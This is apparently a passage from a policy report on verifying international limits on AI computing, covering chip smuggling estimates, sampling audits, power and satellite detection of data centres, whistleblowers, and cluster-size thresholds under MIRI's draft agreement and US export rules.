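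Customs records allow a similar comparison between countries. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. The gap is consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips. It is more a reason to investigate than a count of smuggled chips, because customs officers record the value of servers and two countries may classify or date the same shipment differently. In March 2025, Malaysia's trade minister said that Washington wanted every shipment of NVIDIA chips to Malaysia monitored (Fortune, 2025).

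Records fail when a chip is never entered under its real owner's name. C4ADS (2026), a Washington non-profit that investigates illicit trade, searched Chinese procurement notices, Southeast Asian trade data and company registers. It found 56 restricted NVIDIA chips bought by Chinese universities and research institutions in about six months, and 50 diverted shipments worth about $13.4 million over three years. C4ADS thinks these figures almost certainly understate the problem, since it counted only chips explicitly mentioned in the documents. The figures are far smaller than the smuggling estimates discussed below, so a search of public documents can show that a smuggling route exists but not how many chips pass along it.

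Baker and colleagues propose a check that relies less on paperwork. The verifier picks chips at random from the manufacturers' output and asks to see where each one is. Chips remain subject to this check from production until destruction. A surprisingly small sample can detect a large diversion. If 1 per cent of all chips had been diverted, a random sample of 299 would have a 95 per cent chance of including at least one of them, however many chips the makers had produced. If only 0.1 per cent had been diverted, the sample would need to be about 3,000. The method depends on a complete list of production, so it would miss chips from a factory outside the system. And if an owner cannot present a chip, the verifier learns that something is wrong but not where the chip is.

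### Opening racks at a known site

A floor-to-list audit starts from a plan of the building, which must also include storerooms and locked areas. The inspector numbers every rack position that holds a server and picks some at random. The International Atomic Energy Agency visits nuclear facilities during construction to check that the design it was given is accurate, and Baker and colleagues suggest the same for data centres, so that nobody can add a hidden room.

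Site A has 520 positions, eight of them with undeclared servers. Suppose the inspector opens a random 10 per cent, or 52, and leaves 468 closed. The chance that the first undeclared server is among the closed positions is 468 in 520. If it is, the chance for the next is 467 in 519, and so on:

chance of missing all eight = 468/520 × 467/519 × … × 461/513 ≈ 0.43

The inspector therefore has about a 57 per cent chance of finding at least one hidden server. To raise that chance to 95 per cent, the inspector would need to open 162 positions, or 31 per cent of the site, and to reach 99 per cent, 227 positions. If the operator had hidden only two servers, the inspector would need to open about 78 per cent of the positions for a 95 per cent chance.

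A clean result can be weaker evidence than it seems. Suppose the verifier initially saw a 20 per cent chance that Site A held eight undeclared servers and an 80 per cent chance that it held none. After checking 52 random positions and finding nothing, it should still put the chance of undeclared servers at almost 10 per cent.

How the inspector draws the sample matters as much as its size. If Site A keeps four servers in each rack, the eight undeclared ones could fill two of its 130 racks. An inspector who picked 13 whole racks would open the same number of servers, 52, but would have only a 19 per cent chance of finding any of the eight. Whole racks are more convenient to open, so an inspection team may start choosing them without noticing that this makes detection less likely. The team should also pick the positions after it arrives, because an operator who knew them in advance could move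 the undeclared servers.

With only 520 positions, though, inspectors have little reason to sample. At five minutes each, opening them all would take about 43 hours, or one day for six inspectors. Bigger sites make sampling necessary, but the samples must also be larger. In a building with 12,500 declared servers, inspectors would need to open about 3,900 positions for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one of the same eight. Mixed sites also require larger samples. If Site A shared its building with the bank's 2,000 ordinary servers, the inspector would need to open about 790 positions instead of 162.

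### Cameras, seals and electricity meters

An inspection gives a count for one day. Cameras at the doors and loading bays, and seals that show when someone has opened a rack, help keep that count valid until the next visit. Scher and colleagues quote figures showing that the nuclear agency has more than 1,400 surveillance cameras and over 23,000 seals at nuclear facilities. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, inspectors at designated former production sites could also weigh vehicles leaving the gates, and X-ray some of them, but only if a vehicle was large enough to carry a relevant missile. Checking only large vehicles could miss AI chips, because a server with eight H100s fits in a van.

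These tools can keep a count accurate only if it was accurate to begin with. If the eight undeclared servers were already at Site A when the cameras went up, the footage would show nothing unusual. Cameras record boxes, so someone has to match each box with an entry in the register. At the failure rate assumed earlier, about four chips a week would leave Site A for repair, and a reviewer would have to match each departure with a notice and later with a return. For reasons like these, cameras alone cannot establish that a declaration is complete, so Baker and colleagues class them as supplements.

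Electricity meters could miss the eight extra servers at Site A, though they seem a more promising check because a chip cannot compute without power. At up to 10.2 kilowatts each, the extra servers would add about 82 kilowatts to a load of 5.2 megawatts, or 1.6 per cent. The load at a working site changes by more than that as jobs start and stop, and the cooling load also varies with the weather. A meter at the gate would show the same reading for 512 servers at 80 per cent of full power as for 520 servers at just under 79 per cent. If eight declared servers were off for repair, the eight undeclared ones could run in their place without changing the reading. A meter also cannot detect chips that are switched off.

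With a meter on each rack, the inspector can look for a rack that should be empty but draws 40 kilowatts, which is much easier to spot than an extra 1.6 per cent in the whole building's power draw. Baker and colleagues note that using a smaller number of sensors on racks, instead of one on every chip, costs less but leaves larger margins of error. But the operator must not be able to bypass or alter the rack meters, and the verifier has to know that every power cable in the building runs through one.

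A site-wide power reading still sets an upper limit on how much computing a site can do. A building that never draws more than 6 megawatts cannot be running 10,000 H100s at full power, whatever its operator has declared. The limit rises as chips become more efficient. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) cites an estimate that chip performance per watt grows by a factor of about 1.6 each year. At that rate, a power supply that could run 10,000 H100-equivalents today could run about 41,000 in three years.

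### Finding a site from outside

To find an undeclared site, a verifier has to pick out one building among millions, with no racks to inspect or operator to question. Its chance of success falls quickly as the site gets smaller. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares detection methods for sites of several sizes, and its results broadly agree with the limits in the notes to MIRI's draft.

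| H100-equivalents | Approximate power | Scher and colleagues | Koopmanschap and Barten, if nobody hides the site |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 megawatts | Easy to find | Detectable |
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Probably fairly easy | Mostly detectable |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Unclear | Cooling equipment like a hospital's or hotel's |
| 100 or fewer | 0.1 megawatts or less | May be quite difficult | Fits in a 12-metre container with no distinctive outside sign |

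Analysts studying satellite images look mainly for cooling equipment. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat, usually through cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers, yet its computers fit in about 2,000 square metres. Such equipment is rare on small buildings. In the United States, 3 per cent of commercial buildings under 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43 per cent of larger ones. A 1-megawatt site can use the same kind of air-cooled units as supermarkets and offices, so its cooling equipment would not set it apart from them.

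The evidence for a limit around 10 megawatts comes from one program, by Joshua Clymer, that searches satellite images for data centres. In its test, it identified every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below, which ranged from 0.5 to 3.2 megawatts. The test included no sites between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, the range that contains Site A, at about 5.2 megawatts. Koopmanschap and Barten accept that one public study doesn't establish the smallest site that can be found, and intelligence agencies may do better. Even so, it would be unwise to assume that anyone would spot a second, undeclared site of Site A's size in satellite images.

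Power companies' records have a similar limit. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate that the world has between 335 and 1,325 data centres above 10 megawatts, few enough to check one by one. But a site with 100 H100-equivalents uses about 100 kilowatts, as do millions of mid-sized commercial customers. Scher and colleagues suggest visiting large power users outside the data centre industry, including every aluminium smelter, to make sure that nobody has converted one into a data centre. A foreign verifier would need a power company's cooperation to get its records, but can take satellite images without asking anyone.

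All this assumes that the owner does not try to hide. If the owner does, Koopmanschap and Barten do not rule out hidden sites of 10,000 or even 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think the larger size would be difficult to conceal. They say it is highly uncertain how much could be hidden, and their study did not examine the question closely.

In *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?*, Teague, Rajmohan and Muehlhaeuser (2026) examine how a data center hidden on the seabed might be detected. They find that its heat would probably be detectable from above only in shallow, calm water. Listening for it would work slightly better, although it would be hard to tell whose noise it was. Satellites would be most useful while ships were building or servicing the site, since perhaps only 20 to 30 vessels in the world can lay the power cables. They conclude that a government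 hiding a data center would more probably build it underground or disguise it on land as ordinary industry. The seabed is therefore a smaller worry, but finding underground or disguised sites would take other methods.

### People as a source of evidence

A large training site needs many people, even if it is hidden. Technicians replace failed parts, electricians maintain the power supply, and someone orders the equipment. When Meta trained its largest Llama 3 model on 16,384 H100s, the run had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days. Teague and colleagues use this figure to show how much hands-on maintenance such work requires. At the same rate, a run on Site A's 4,096 chips would have about two interruptions a day. Not all of them would require a visit to the rack, but it would be hard to keep the site running if nobody entered it.

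Three of the six layers in Baker and colleagues' scheme rely on what people know: whistleblower programmes, interviews with staff, and intelligence work by national governments. Each could in principle expose a hidden site or extra servers at a known one, and none needs new technology. In papers on leading models, Baker and colleagues counted 287 named contributors for GPT-4, 529 for Llama 3 and 1,254 for Gemini. These totals probably leave out many others who would know something, such as building workers and suppliers.

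Whistleblowers are most useful if employees know what their employer has declared. A technician at Site A who saw a list of 512 servers but regularly worked on 520 could report a specific discrepancy. Baker and colleagues suggest letting staff view some of the employer's claims in confidence and meet the verifier regularly in person, so that an employer or a government cannot easily prevent contact. They would limit the verifier's questions to an agreed subject to protect trade secrets. Interviews can also expose a violation when several people give conflicting accounts. Better lie detection would make interviews more reliable, but Baker and colleagues do not recommend developing it because governments could abuse it.

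Rewards may encourage people to report undeclared chips. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, proposes paying people who report illegal chip exports. The proposal is modelled on the American programme for securities fraud, which has paid whistleblowers more than $2.2 billion since 2011. They receive between 10 and 30 per cent of a penalty, so their reports led to penalties of at least $7 billion. But securities fraud usually leaves documents that an investigator can demand, and a technician who exposes a government project in an authoritarian state risks much more than losing a job.

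Whistleblowers are least likely to expose small schemes, since two or three trusted people could install eight servers at Site A and look after them. A state can also vet its staff, watch them and tell each person as little as possible. Scher and colleagues still expect whistleblowers to be very useful in checks between countries, partly because governments would sign such an agreement only when concern about AI was widespread. That is plausible but speculative. Baker and colleagues warn that AI may reduce the number of people a project needs. Automation would replace engineers sooner than the people who build and repair the site, so verifiers should probably put more effort into reaching electricians and technicians than into reaching researchers.

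The nuclear agency has often learned of violations from national intelligence services. An AI verifier should expect the same and be ready to accept tips. But an intelligence service may refuse to reveal its source or have its own reasons for making an accusation, so a tip is best treated as grounds for a visit, which could be a challenge inspection at short notice.

### Following chips or looking for buildings

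Because small data centres are hard to detect, Scher and Thiergart argue that verifiers should concentrate on tracking chips from the factory instead of searching for sites. They expect that developers will be able to spread one training run across many sites, so twenty sites of 5,000 chips could replace one site of 100,000. Each small site would need only about 6 megawatts, roughly what 5,500 American homes use, and they think a state that already had the chips could hide one.

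They also argue that a search for data centres would turn up too many buildings. In 2024 more than 80 per cent of data centres' power was used for work other than AI, and some of the buildings house classified government networks, so no state wants foreigners to enter them. An inspector who did get in would still have to look for AI chips, and those come from only a few factories.

Baker and colleagues similarly treat satellite images and inspections of suspicious buildings as supplements, because neither would easily detect well-hidden sites or training divided among many small ones. Their main evidence would come from records of each chip's custody, from people, and eventually from chips or servers that block forbidden work. They still see value in the weaker methods because an owner hiding a site from satellites has to hire more contractors and pay for more unusual construction, which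 creates more possible witnesses.

There is a strong case for tracking chips that have not yet been made. Koopmanschap and Barten note that if a verifier could track all new chips from the factory, it would need to search for hidden sites only once, when an agreement began. For chips already sold, the verifier must rely on old sales records and then search for hidden sites, so it needs both methods at the start. Scher and Thiergart recommend monitoring data centres as well as tracking chips. They think monitoring data centres alone may be enough for domestic regulation, where the operator is less likely to have a state's help in hiding anything.

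MIRI's draft sets target dates for finding existing chips. Authorities would find clusters above 10,000 H100-equivalents on the first day, those above 1,000 by the tenth day, those above 100 by the hundredth, and the rest within two years. Most chips are in a few large sites, so most of the world's AI computing power would come under monitoring early, even though most clusters would not. The later targets look ambitious because clusters of about 100 H100-equivalents are hard to detect.

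### How many chips are already missing

Smugglers have already moved a large number of chips, so no verifier could start with a complete record of where chips are. Most estimates of this smuggling cover chips taken into China in breach of American export rules.

| Source | Period | Central estimate | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| CNAS | 2024 | 140,000 chips | 10,000 to several hundred thousand |
| Scher and colleagues | To late 2025 | None given | 100,000 to 1 million H100s |
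| ChinaTalk, as Epoch AI reports it | To the end of 2025 | 452,000 H100-equivalents | 194,000 to 1.3 million |
| Epoch AI | To the end of 2025 | 660,000 H100-equivalents | 290,000 to 1.6 million |

Epoch AI reached its figure in two ways. The first method added up the chips alleged in indictments and press reports to have left legitimate channels, which came to almost 300,000 H100-equivalents. Adjusting for possibly false allegations and undetected cases raised this to about 530,000. The second method multiplied the likely number of sellers in China by the amount each might sell, which gave about 700,000. Both estimates have wide ranges.

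The largest unknown is the share of smuggling that has been discovered. Epoch AI assumed between 10 and 80 per cent, with a median of 25 per cent, based partly on experience with tax evasion and corporate fraud. The three estimates are also less independent than they seem, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS figure, Epoch AI borrowed part of the CNAS method, and all three rely on much of the same journalism.

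The accounts of chips worldwide are also incomplete. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch AI could link 15.7 million of 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them, but had identified the sites of only 15 per cent. The 15 per cent figure makes the accounts look less complete than they are, because Epoch AI was looking only for large sites. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that further work could trace many of the remaining 4.5 million chips and leave about a million unaccounted for. They treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster, but a million chips is a very high limit.

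Ordinary bookkeeping can produce errors of the same size. In April 2026 Epoch AI found that it had inflated its world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or 5 per cent, by failing to subtract some of Oracle's chips from another category. The correction was larger than its central estimate of all the chips smuggled into China. The amounts are also growing. The American firm Broadcom shipped about 2 million H100-equivalents of AI chips in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. A 1 per cent error in that figure would be 20,000 H100-equivalents, nearly five times the size of Site A.

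An error in the opening stock stays in every later balance, even if every chip made afterwards is recorded perfectly. Epoch AI's comparison implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents by legal purchase or domestic production by the end of 2025. Adding the range for smuggling gives a total between about 1.5 million and 2.8 million. If China declared 1.5 million, a verifier using these figures could not tell an honest declaration from one that left out 1.3 million, enough for more than 300 sites like Site A.

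The uncertainty can also make an honest government look dishonest. If the verifier expected a country to have 1.9 million H100-equivalents and it truthfully declared 1.5 million, it would seem to be hiding 400,000 and could not easily prove otherwise. But if the verifier overlooked gaps of that size to avoid false accusations, a dishonest government could hide that many.

Smuggled chips become somewhat less of a problem over time. If 5 per cent of 660,000 smuggled H100-equivalents failed each year, about 510,000 would still work after five years, but they would be a much smaller share of the world's computing power. Scher and colleagues argue that the absolute number is what matters, because a hidden cluster does not become less dangerous when others buy more chips. One per cent of those 660,000 would be more than Site A holds.

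The only way to reduce the opening error is to find the old chips or persuade their owners to bring them in. Scher and colleagues suggest that governments buy undeclared chips, or let owners keep them if they move them to monitored sites, perhaps encouraged by cheap electricity. They would also have governments buy broken chips at a lower price, so that nobody repairs them for use elsewhere. Owners of smuggled chips would need protection from prosecution, since coming forward would otherwise mean admitting to a crime. Such a programme would suit companies and small dealers who want their money back. It would do little about chips that a government had deliberately hidden. To find those, the verifier would still depend on intelligence and on people willing to talk.

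## Setting the limit on cluster size

A government can ban clusters above a set size, or allow them only if inspectors monitor them. It can also give each company or country a quota of chips, which limits how many chips each can hold but not how it groups them into clusters.

For Site A, a quota of 1,024 chips would be much harsher than a ban on clusters above that size. The operator could comply with the ban by splitting its network, but to meet the quota it would have to sell or retire the other 3,072 chips. A national quota of 50,000 chips might not affect Site A, and one company could put all 50,000 in a single cluster.

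MIRI's draft agreement, by Scher and colleagues, sets a monitoring threshold of 16 H100-equivalents. In practice the threshold could become a ban, because operators must switch off any chips that the technical body cannot monitor well enough to rule out forbidden work. The draft also lets the agreement's Executive Council, initially the United States and China, limit how many AI chips the world makes each year, so that no country can stockpile chips, leave the agreement and race ahead.

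### From a number of chips to a length of time

A cap on chips limits how fast a model can be trained. The time a training run takes is its total FLOP divided by the chips' combined peak speed multiplied by their utilisation, the share of that peak they achieve in practice. An H100 peaks at about 1.98 × 10¹⁵ FLOP/s at 8-bit precision. The table assumes that precision and 50 per cent utilisation, which Scher and colleagues consider realistic but optimistic.

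| H100s | 10²² FLOP | 10²⁴ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 7.3 days | 2 years | 200 years |
| 64 | 1.8 days | 6 months | 50 years |
| 1,024 | 2.7 hours | 11 days | 3.1 years |
| 4,096 (Site A) | 41 minutes | 2.9 days | 9.4 months |

The first two totals are limits in MIRI's draft, which would require approval and monitoring for training runs above 10²² FLOP and prohibit runs above 10²⁴. Someone with 16 undeclared chips could reach the lower limit in a week but would need two years to reach the upper one.

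These times depend heavily on numerical precision. At 16 bits, every figure in the table doubles, so 16 chips would need four years for 10²⁴ FLOP. Newer chips can also compute with 4-bit numbers. MIRI's cluster limit is set in TPP, which counts a 4-bit operation as a quarter of a 16-bit one, so a group of chips rated at 16 H100-equivalents might reach 10²⁴ FLOP in one year if 4-bit training worked as well as training at higher precision.

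The draft measures the size of a training run by the actual number of operations or their 16-bit equivalent, whichever is higher. A developer cannot make a run look smaller by using 8-bit numbers, because each 8-bit operation still counts as one. This counting rule only affects when a run becomes illegal and doesn't slow the chips down.

A cap on chips also doesn't limit total computation unless something limits how long they run. Sixteen H100s running for ten years could perform 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, five times the draft's upper limit. MIRI expects its halt might have to last for decades. Developers don't normally start a run that takes years, because a later run with better chips and methods would overtake it before it finished. A halt to AI research would weaken that reason, so a patient group might find a two-year run worthwhile.

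A rule could limit total computation directly by giving each owner a budget of chip-hours. Sixteen chips running for a year use about 140,000 chip-hours, enough for 5 × 10²³ FLOP. But someone would have to meter those hours, and the purpose of exempting small clusters is to avoid monitoring them.

The draft's limit on further training of existing models is easier to reach. It prohibits more than 10²³ FLOP of further training on a model made before the agreement, because between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ FLOP by mid-2025, and anyone can download some of them. Sixteen H100s could reach the limit in 73 days if the model fit in their memory. The 16-chip limit would therefore slow the training of new models much more than the improvement of existing ones.

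### The dispute over 16 chips

Scher and colleagues had several reasons for choosing a limit of 16, besides the time it would take to reach 10²⁴ FLOP. The limit would affect few individuals, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and a few old games consoles would not exceed it. Such a cluster could perform 10²² FLOP in about a week, but models trained with that much computation have so far seemed harmless. A lower limit would also be harder to enforce, because small clusters are difficult to find. Scher and colleagues still think the limit might have to fall to 8, which would double the time needed to reach 10²⁴ FLOP from two years to four.

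In a public discussion of the proposal, one reader argued that a limit of 16 chips was too low and that about 64 would be adequate. The largest training runs had used around 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, which would take 16 H100s almost 2,000 years at 16-bit precision. Since those runs had not caused a catastrophe, the reader thought it would be enough if a comparable run took about 50 years. The reader arrived at 64 chips by also allowing for a tenfold improvement in algorithms.

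The reply defending the draft said that the agreement would prohibit runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, 1/500 of the limit the reader had assumed, and that this difference explained most of the disagreement. It also recommended assuming 8-bit precision, which would halve the reader's figure of 50 years to 25.

The dispute is mainly about how large a training run is dangerous. A cluster of 64 chips could reach 10²⁴ in six months, so it would be too large if that is the right limit. It would take five years to reach 10²⁵, so if that limit were acceptable, a cap of 16 chips would be stricter than necessary. The reader's allowance for better algorithms also looks too small. Scher and colleagues cite research showing that the computing needed for a given capability has fallen by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a tenfold improvement would take about two years.

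Clusters become hard to detect below about 100 chips, and both limits are under that size, so the difficulty of detection gives little reason to prefer either. A limit of 64 would exempt laboratories that own three to eight servers, but verifiers would probably miss many of those laboratories anyway if they did not declare their chips. A lower limit does make it easier to act on a discovery. An inspector who found 40 undeclared H100s in a warehouse could treat them as a violation under MIRI's draft, but not under a limit of 64.

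### Where a cluster ends

A limit on cluster size also needs a rule for which chips to count together. Suppose Site A's operator wires its building as two fast networks of 2,048 chips each, joined by a slow 10-gigabit cable. The operator also owns another 1,024 chips in a different town.

| Chips count together if they share | Resulting clusters | How to stay under a limit |
|---|---|---|
| A building | 4,096 and 1,024 | Use more buildings |
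| A fast network | 2,048, 2,048 and 1,024 | Slow the links |
| An owner | 5,120 | Divide the chips among companies |
| A job | Depends on the work | Conceal that the chips are cooperating |

The job is the most relevant of these because the danger comes from chips training a model together, but it is also the hardest to prove. MIRI's *Catching illicit distributed training operations during an AI pause* (2026) points out that the original draft covered any chips networked to work together, but the owner of many small groups could deny that the groups were working together. Buildings are easier to check, though two groups of chips in one building may be unrelated.

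Rules can combine these tests in different ways. The 2023 American order covered only clusters that met both its building test and its network test, while MIRI's definition applies to chips that meet any one of its tests. In April 2026 MIRI added a test of total chip memory to make training across many small sites harder. Ownership isn't part of the definition. That seems right for a monitoring threshold, because owning chips in two distant towns doesn't make them one machine.

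The three bandwidth figures in these texts, 25, 100 and 300 gigabits per second, would have quite different effects. In ordinary training, groups of chips work on different data and then exchange updates to the model. For a model with 70 billion parameters, one update at 16-bit precision is 140 gigabytes. If the chips compute for ten seconds and then wait while one copy of the update crosses the link, the wait would be about 45 seconds at 25 gigabits per second, 11 seconds at 100 and 4 seconds at 300.

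| Link speed | Time to send the update | Share of time spent computing |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second, a fast home connection | 19 minutes | 1% |
| 25 gigabits per second | 45 seconds | 18% |
| 100 gigabits per second | 11 seconds | 47% |
| 300 gigabits per second | 4 seconds | 73% |

The example is simplified, because real systems can compress data and send it while they compute. But it shows that an operator could keep its links just under 300 gigabits per second and still train fairly efficiently, while a limit of 25 gigabits per second would make ordinary training very slow. MIRI chose 25 because that is slower than the links between AI servers but faster than almost any internet connection outside a data centre. Training methods that exchange updates less often weaken all three tests.

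MIRI's test could also cover equipment poorly suited to training, because it adds up the bandwidth between all the machines in a group. Suppose a university has 60 workstations across its campus, each with one RTX 4090 gaming card and a 1-gigabit-per-second network connection. Together the cards equal about 20 H100s and the connections add up to 60 gigabits per second, so on a literal reading the campus has a covered cluster. A limit on bandwidth per machine would avoid this, and large groups of machines in one building would still be covered because of their location.

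### Changing the line as technology improves

If algorithms keep improving threefold each year, a limit of 16 H100s would have to fall to about five chips after one year, two after two years and less than one after three years to restrict capability equally. Scher and colleagues expect that ordinary consumer computers would eventually become dangerous. They doubt that anyone could monitor those computers and think it would be wrong to try.

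Their draft therefore prohibits research that would make AI training more efficient. This is one of its most controversial provisions, but a fixed cap on chips cannot stay effective for long without something like it. Efficiency can also improve in jumps. By one estimate they cite, the transformer, the design behind today's language models, cut the computing needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to about two years of normal progress. A regulator that lowered the limit once a year could fall far behind after such a discovery.

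The draft's numbers may already be out of date. It sets the prohibition at 10²⁴ FLOP partly because this was slightly less than developers had used for models near the state of the art in August 2025. If algorithms have since improved at the same rate, a training run of that size in December 2026 would achieve about as much as one of 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP did in August 2025. The Chinese company DeepSeek used roughly that much compute to train its reasoning model, R1.

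As hardware improves, a regulator may want to raise the limit to spare hobbyists and small firms, even as better algorithms give it a reason to lower the limit. Lennart Heim, then at the research organisation RAND, argued in ChinaTalk's *EMERGENCY EDITION*, a podcast about export controls, that chips improve exponentially and will eventually cross any fixed line. More products also include AI features, so a rule written for data centres might one day cover a powerful desktop computer. The cost of 16 H100-equivalents will fall well below $500,000, and more hobbyists and small firms will be able to afford them.

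Lawmakers could exempt cheap hardware by adding a cost threshold. California's legislature applied one to AI models in SB 1047, a 2024 bill that the governor vetoed. In its final form, the bill covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations only if the computing power used cost more than $100 million. As computing became cheaper, larger models would have escaped the rule. A cost threshold protects small developers, but it would be a poor way to limit capability.

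In *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, Pistillo, Van Arsdale and colleagues recommend using a computing threshold as a filter to pick out cases for closer examination, and setting up a mechanism to update it. Their advice is about the size of training runs, but it applies equally to clusters. If the threshold becomes outdated, a filter wastes inspectors' time or misses some cases, but a ban is worse because it either stops harmless work or permits dangerous work unchecked.

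Under MIRI's draft, the head of the technical body can change the limit immediately if waiting would create a security risk. The change lasts 30 days unless the Executive Council approves it, and either the United States or China can block approval. This allows a quick response to a discovery, but if the limit fell from 16 to 8, everyone with two eight-chip servers would suddenly have a covered cluster that might no longer be covered a month later. An emergency change should probably require owners only to declare their chips and stop moving them, and consolidation should wait until the council has decided.

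National governments can act faster than that council. The Commerce Department issued its November 2026 export rule as an "interim final rule". This form lets an agency skip much of the usual process (Johnson, 2026, *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*). The rule took effect three days after the department announced it, and the public has 60 days to comment afterwards. Speed is useful when technology changes quickly, but operators plan data centres years ahead and need some idea of what the limit will be.

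### Quotas in the AI Diffusion Rule

The United States published such a forecast in January 2025. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, set limits on advanced chips for each country and company through 2027. As Heim explained to ChinaTalk, the United States and 18 close allies could buy chips freely, countries under American arms embargoes could buy none, and most of the world could buy a limited number. These limits were measured in TPP.

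| Limit for the middle group | TPP | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Small orders, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Ordinary licences, per country, 2025 to 2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Approved local company, per country, early 2025 | 633 million | 40,000 |
| Approved local company, per country, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| Approved local company, per country, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

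Site A would have used about 8 per cent of a country's allocation. The allocation could double if the government promised to protect the chips in line with American security interests. The allocation didn't cap the country's total number of chips, because chips held by approved companies didn't count towards it. Three approved companies in one country could together have held almost a million H100-equivalents by 2027.

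The allowance for small orders limited how many chips a buyer could purchase each year, but not how many it could accumulate. A buyer who ordered the maximum in each of three calendar years could have acquired as many chips as Site A has and connected them all. A rule meant to keep clusters small would also need to limit how many chips a buyer holds.

To set the company limits, the Bureau of Industry and Security estimated how large a cluster the most advanced models would need over the next three years, then set the limits about 12 months behind that estimate. The government wanted to keep foreign companies behind American ones, so its limits could rise as the technology advanced. MIRI wants to hold capability constant, which would require lowering the limit over time. A published schedule helps companies plan, but its limits depend on a forecast. If leading clusters had grown more slowly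 than expected, the 12-month gap would have shrunk.

American and allied cloud companies could qualify for a different quota, based on shares of their own computing power. They could place up to 25 per cent of it outside the allied countries, with no more than 7 per cent in any one non-allied country. American companies also had to keep at least half in the United States. Such a quota grows with the company, so it doesn't need frequent revision, but it doesn't limit absolute size. A company with a million H100-equivalents could have put 70,000 in one non-allied country, and could have raised that number by building more at home.

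The rule was surprisingly generous in no longer counting lost and broken chips towards a quota. It treated chips that the owner had resold or moved elsewhere the same way. A false report of breakage would therefore have let an owner buy more chips. MIRI's requirement of certified destruction would suit a quota better.

Critics worried about the effect on trade and on smaller companies. Dylan Patel of SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, told ChinaTalk that NVIDIA would lose sales because Western data centres lacked the space for all the chips that other countries would no longer buy. Jimmy Goodrich, a RAND consultant, thought large cloud companies had the lawyers and resources to get licences, but a small provider in a country like Nepal might not. The rule could therefore have pushed smaller countries towards renting from American companies instead of building their own data centres.

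Nobody found out how well the quotas would have worked. Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule, but the government decided that month not to enforce it and formally removed most of it in November 2026.

### The November 2026 rule on remote access

The rule that removed those quotas introduced a much lower threshold for a narrower purpose. A Chinese company that cannot import advanced American chips can still rent them in another country. According to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Commerce Department had held since 2009 that its export rules didn't cover providing computing power through the cloud. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes the new rule as a way to stop companies from using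 such arrangements to get round existing restrictions.

An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" computing power to companies based in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo. Foreign subsidiaries of those companies count too. Another law firm's account, Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), gives the threshold as 12 million TPP, which equals about 758 H100s, or 95 eight-chip servers.

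Site A has more than five times that capacity, but the threshold applies only to the capacity these customers can use. If Site A were in Malaysia and rented 700 H100s to Chinese companies, it would be under the threshold, but the rule would apply if it rented them 800.

The threshold covers "linked data centers" as well as single sites. Morrison Foerster describes linked data centers as facilities networked to share resources, balance workloads and replicate data as a unified whole. This definition depends on how the sites work together and, as the firm describes it, doesn't include a minimum bandwidth, so an operator cannot avoid it just by slowing the connection between sites. But an operator may find it hard to know whether ordinary cloud services make two of its sites "linked", because nearly every large cloud company copies data between sites and moves work among them. The firm expects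 the threshold and the method of adding sites together to be important subjects for public comments.

The rule also covers later changes in use. If an operator imported chips to serve local hospitals and then rented 800 of them to a Chinese company, it would need a licence even though the original export was legal. A licence requirement based on customers is therefore harder to monitor than a limit on chips, since a site can cross the threshold by changing customers, without installing any hardware. Data centres that were already above the threshold have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence or risk future export restrictions.

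The threshold seems reasonable for its stated purpose. The rule, as Johnson quotes it, is meant to hinder companies from countries of concern in using American chips to train advanced models. With 758 H100s, at the same precision and utilisation as before, a customer would need about 21 years for a run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP, but only about five months for one of 10²⁵, and it could certainly fine-tune existing models. The rule would make frontier training difficult at any one site while allowing much ordinary business. MIRI's threshold is 47 times lower because MIRI is trying to prevent much smaller runs.

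### What a low limit would cost

How burdensome a 16-chip limit is depends mostly on what the rules require of clusters above it. Under MIRI's draft, owners of large data centres could keep their chips in place and continue to run existing models, with monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters above the limit might have to move their chips into a larger data centre and use them remotely. Scher and colleagues don't consider this onerous because many companies already rent computing power this way. That is a reasonable view for many businesses, but a laboratory that needs its computers beside an instrument, or a hospital that keeps patient data on site, would have more trouble.

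Scientists who train their own models would face a heavier burden. Suppose a research hospital has 24 H100s and wants to train a model on medical images. The training run would reach 10²² FLOP after about five days, and any larger run would need approval before it started. The hospital would have to provide its code and give the technical body's staff supervised access to its data. Inspectors representing the United States and China would have to be present and approve the run in writing, and the run could use only methods on an approved list. The draft allows exemptions for medical technology, self-driving vehicles and safety testing, but the technical body would have to grant them, and either country on the council could block them.

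Pistillo and colleagues argue that computing thresholds can target dangerous systems without burdening universities and small companies, because training at the frontier costs millions of dollars. This is a good argument for thresholds near the frontier, but it doesn't apply well to a limit of 16 chips, which many university departments and start-ups could exceed with their third server.

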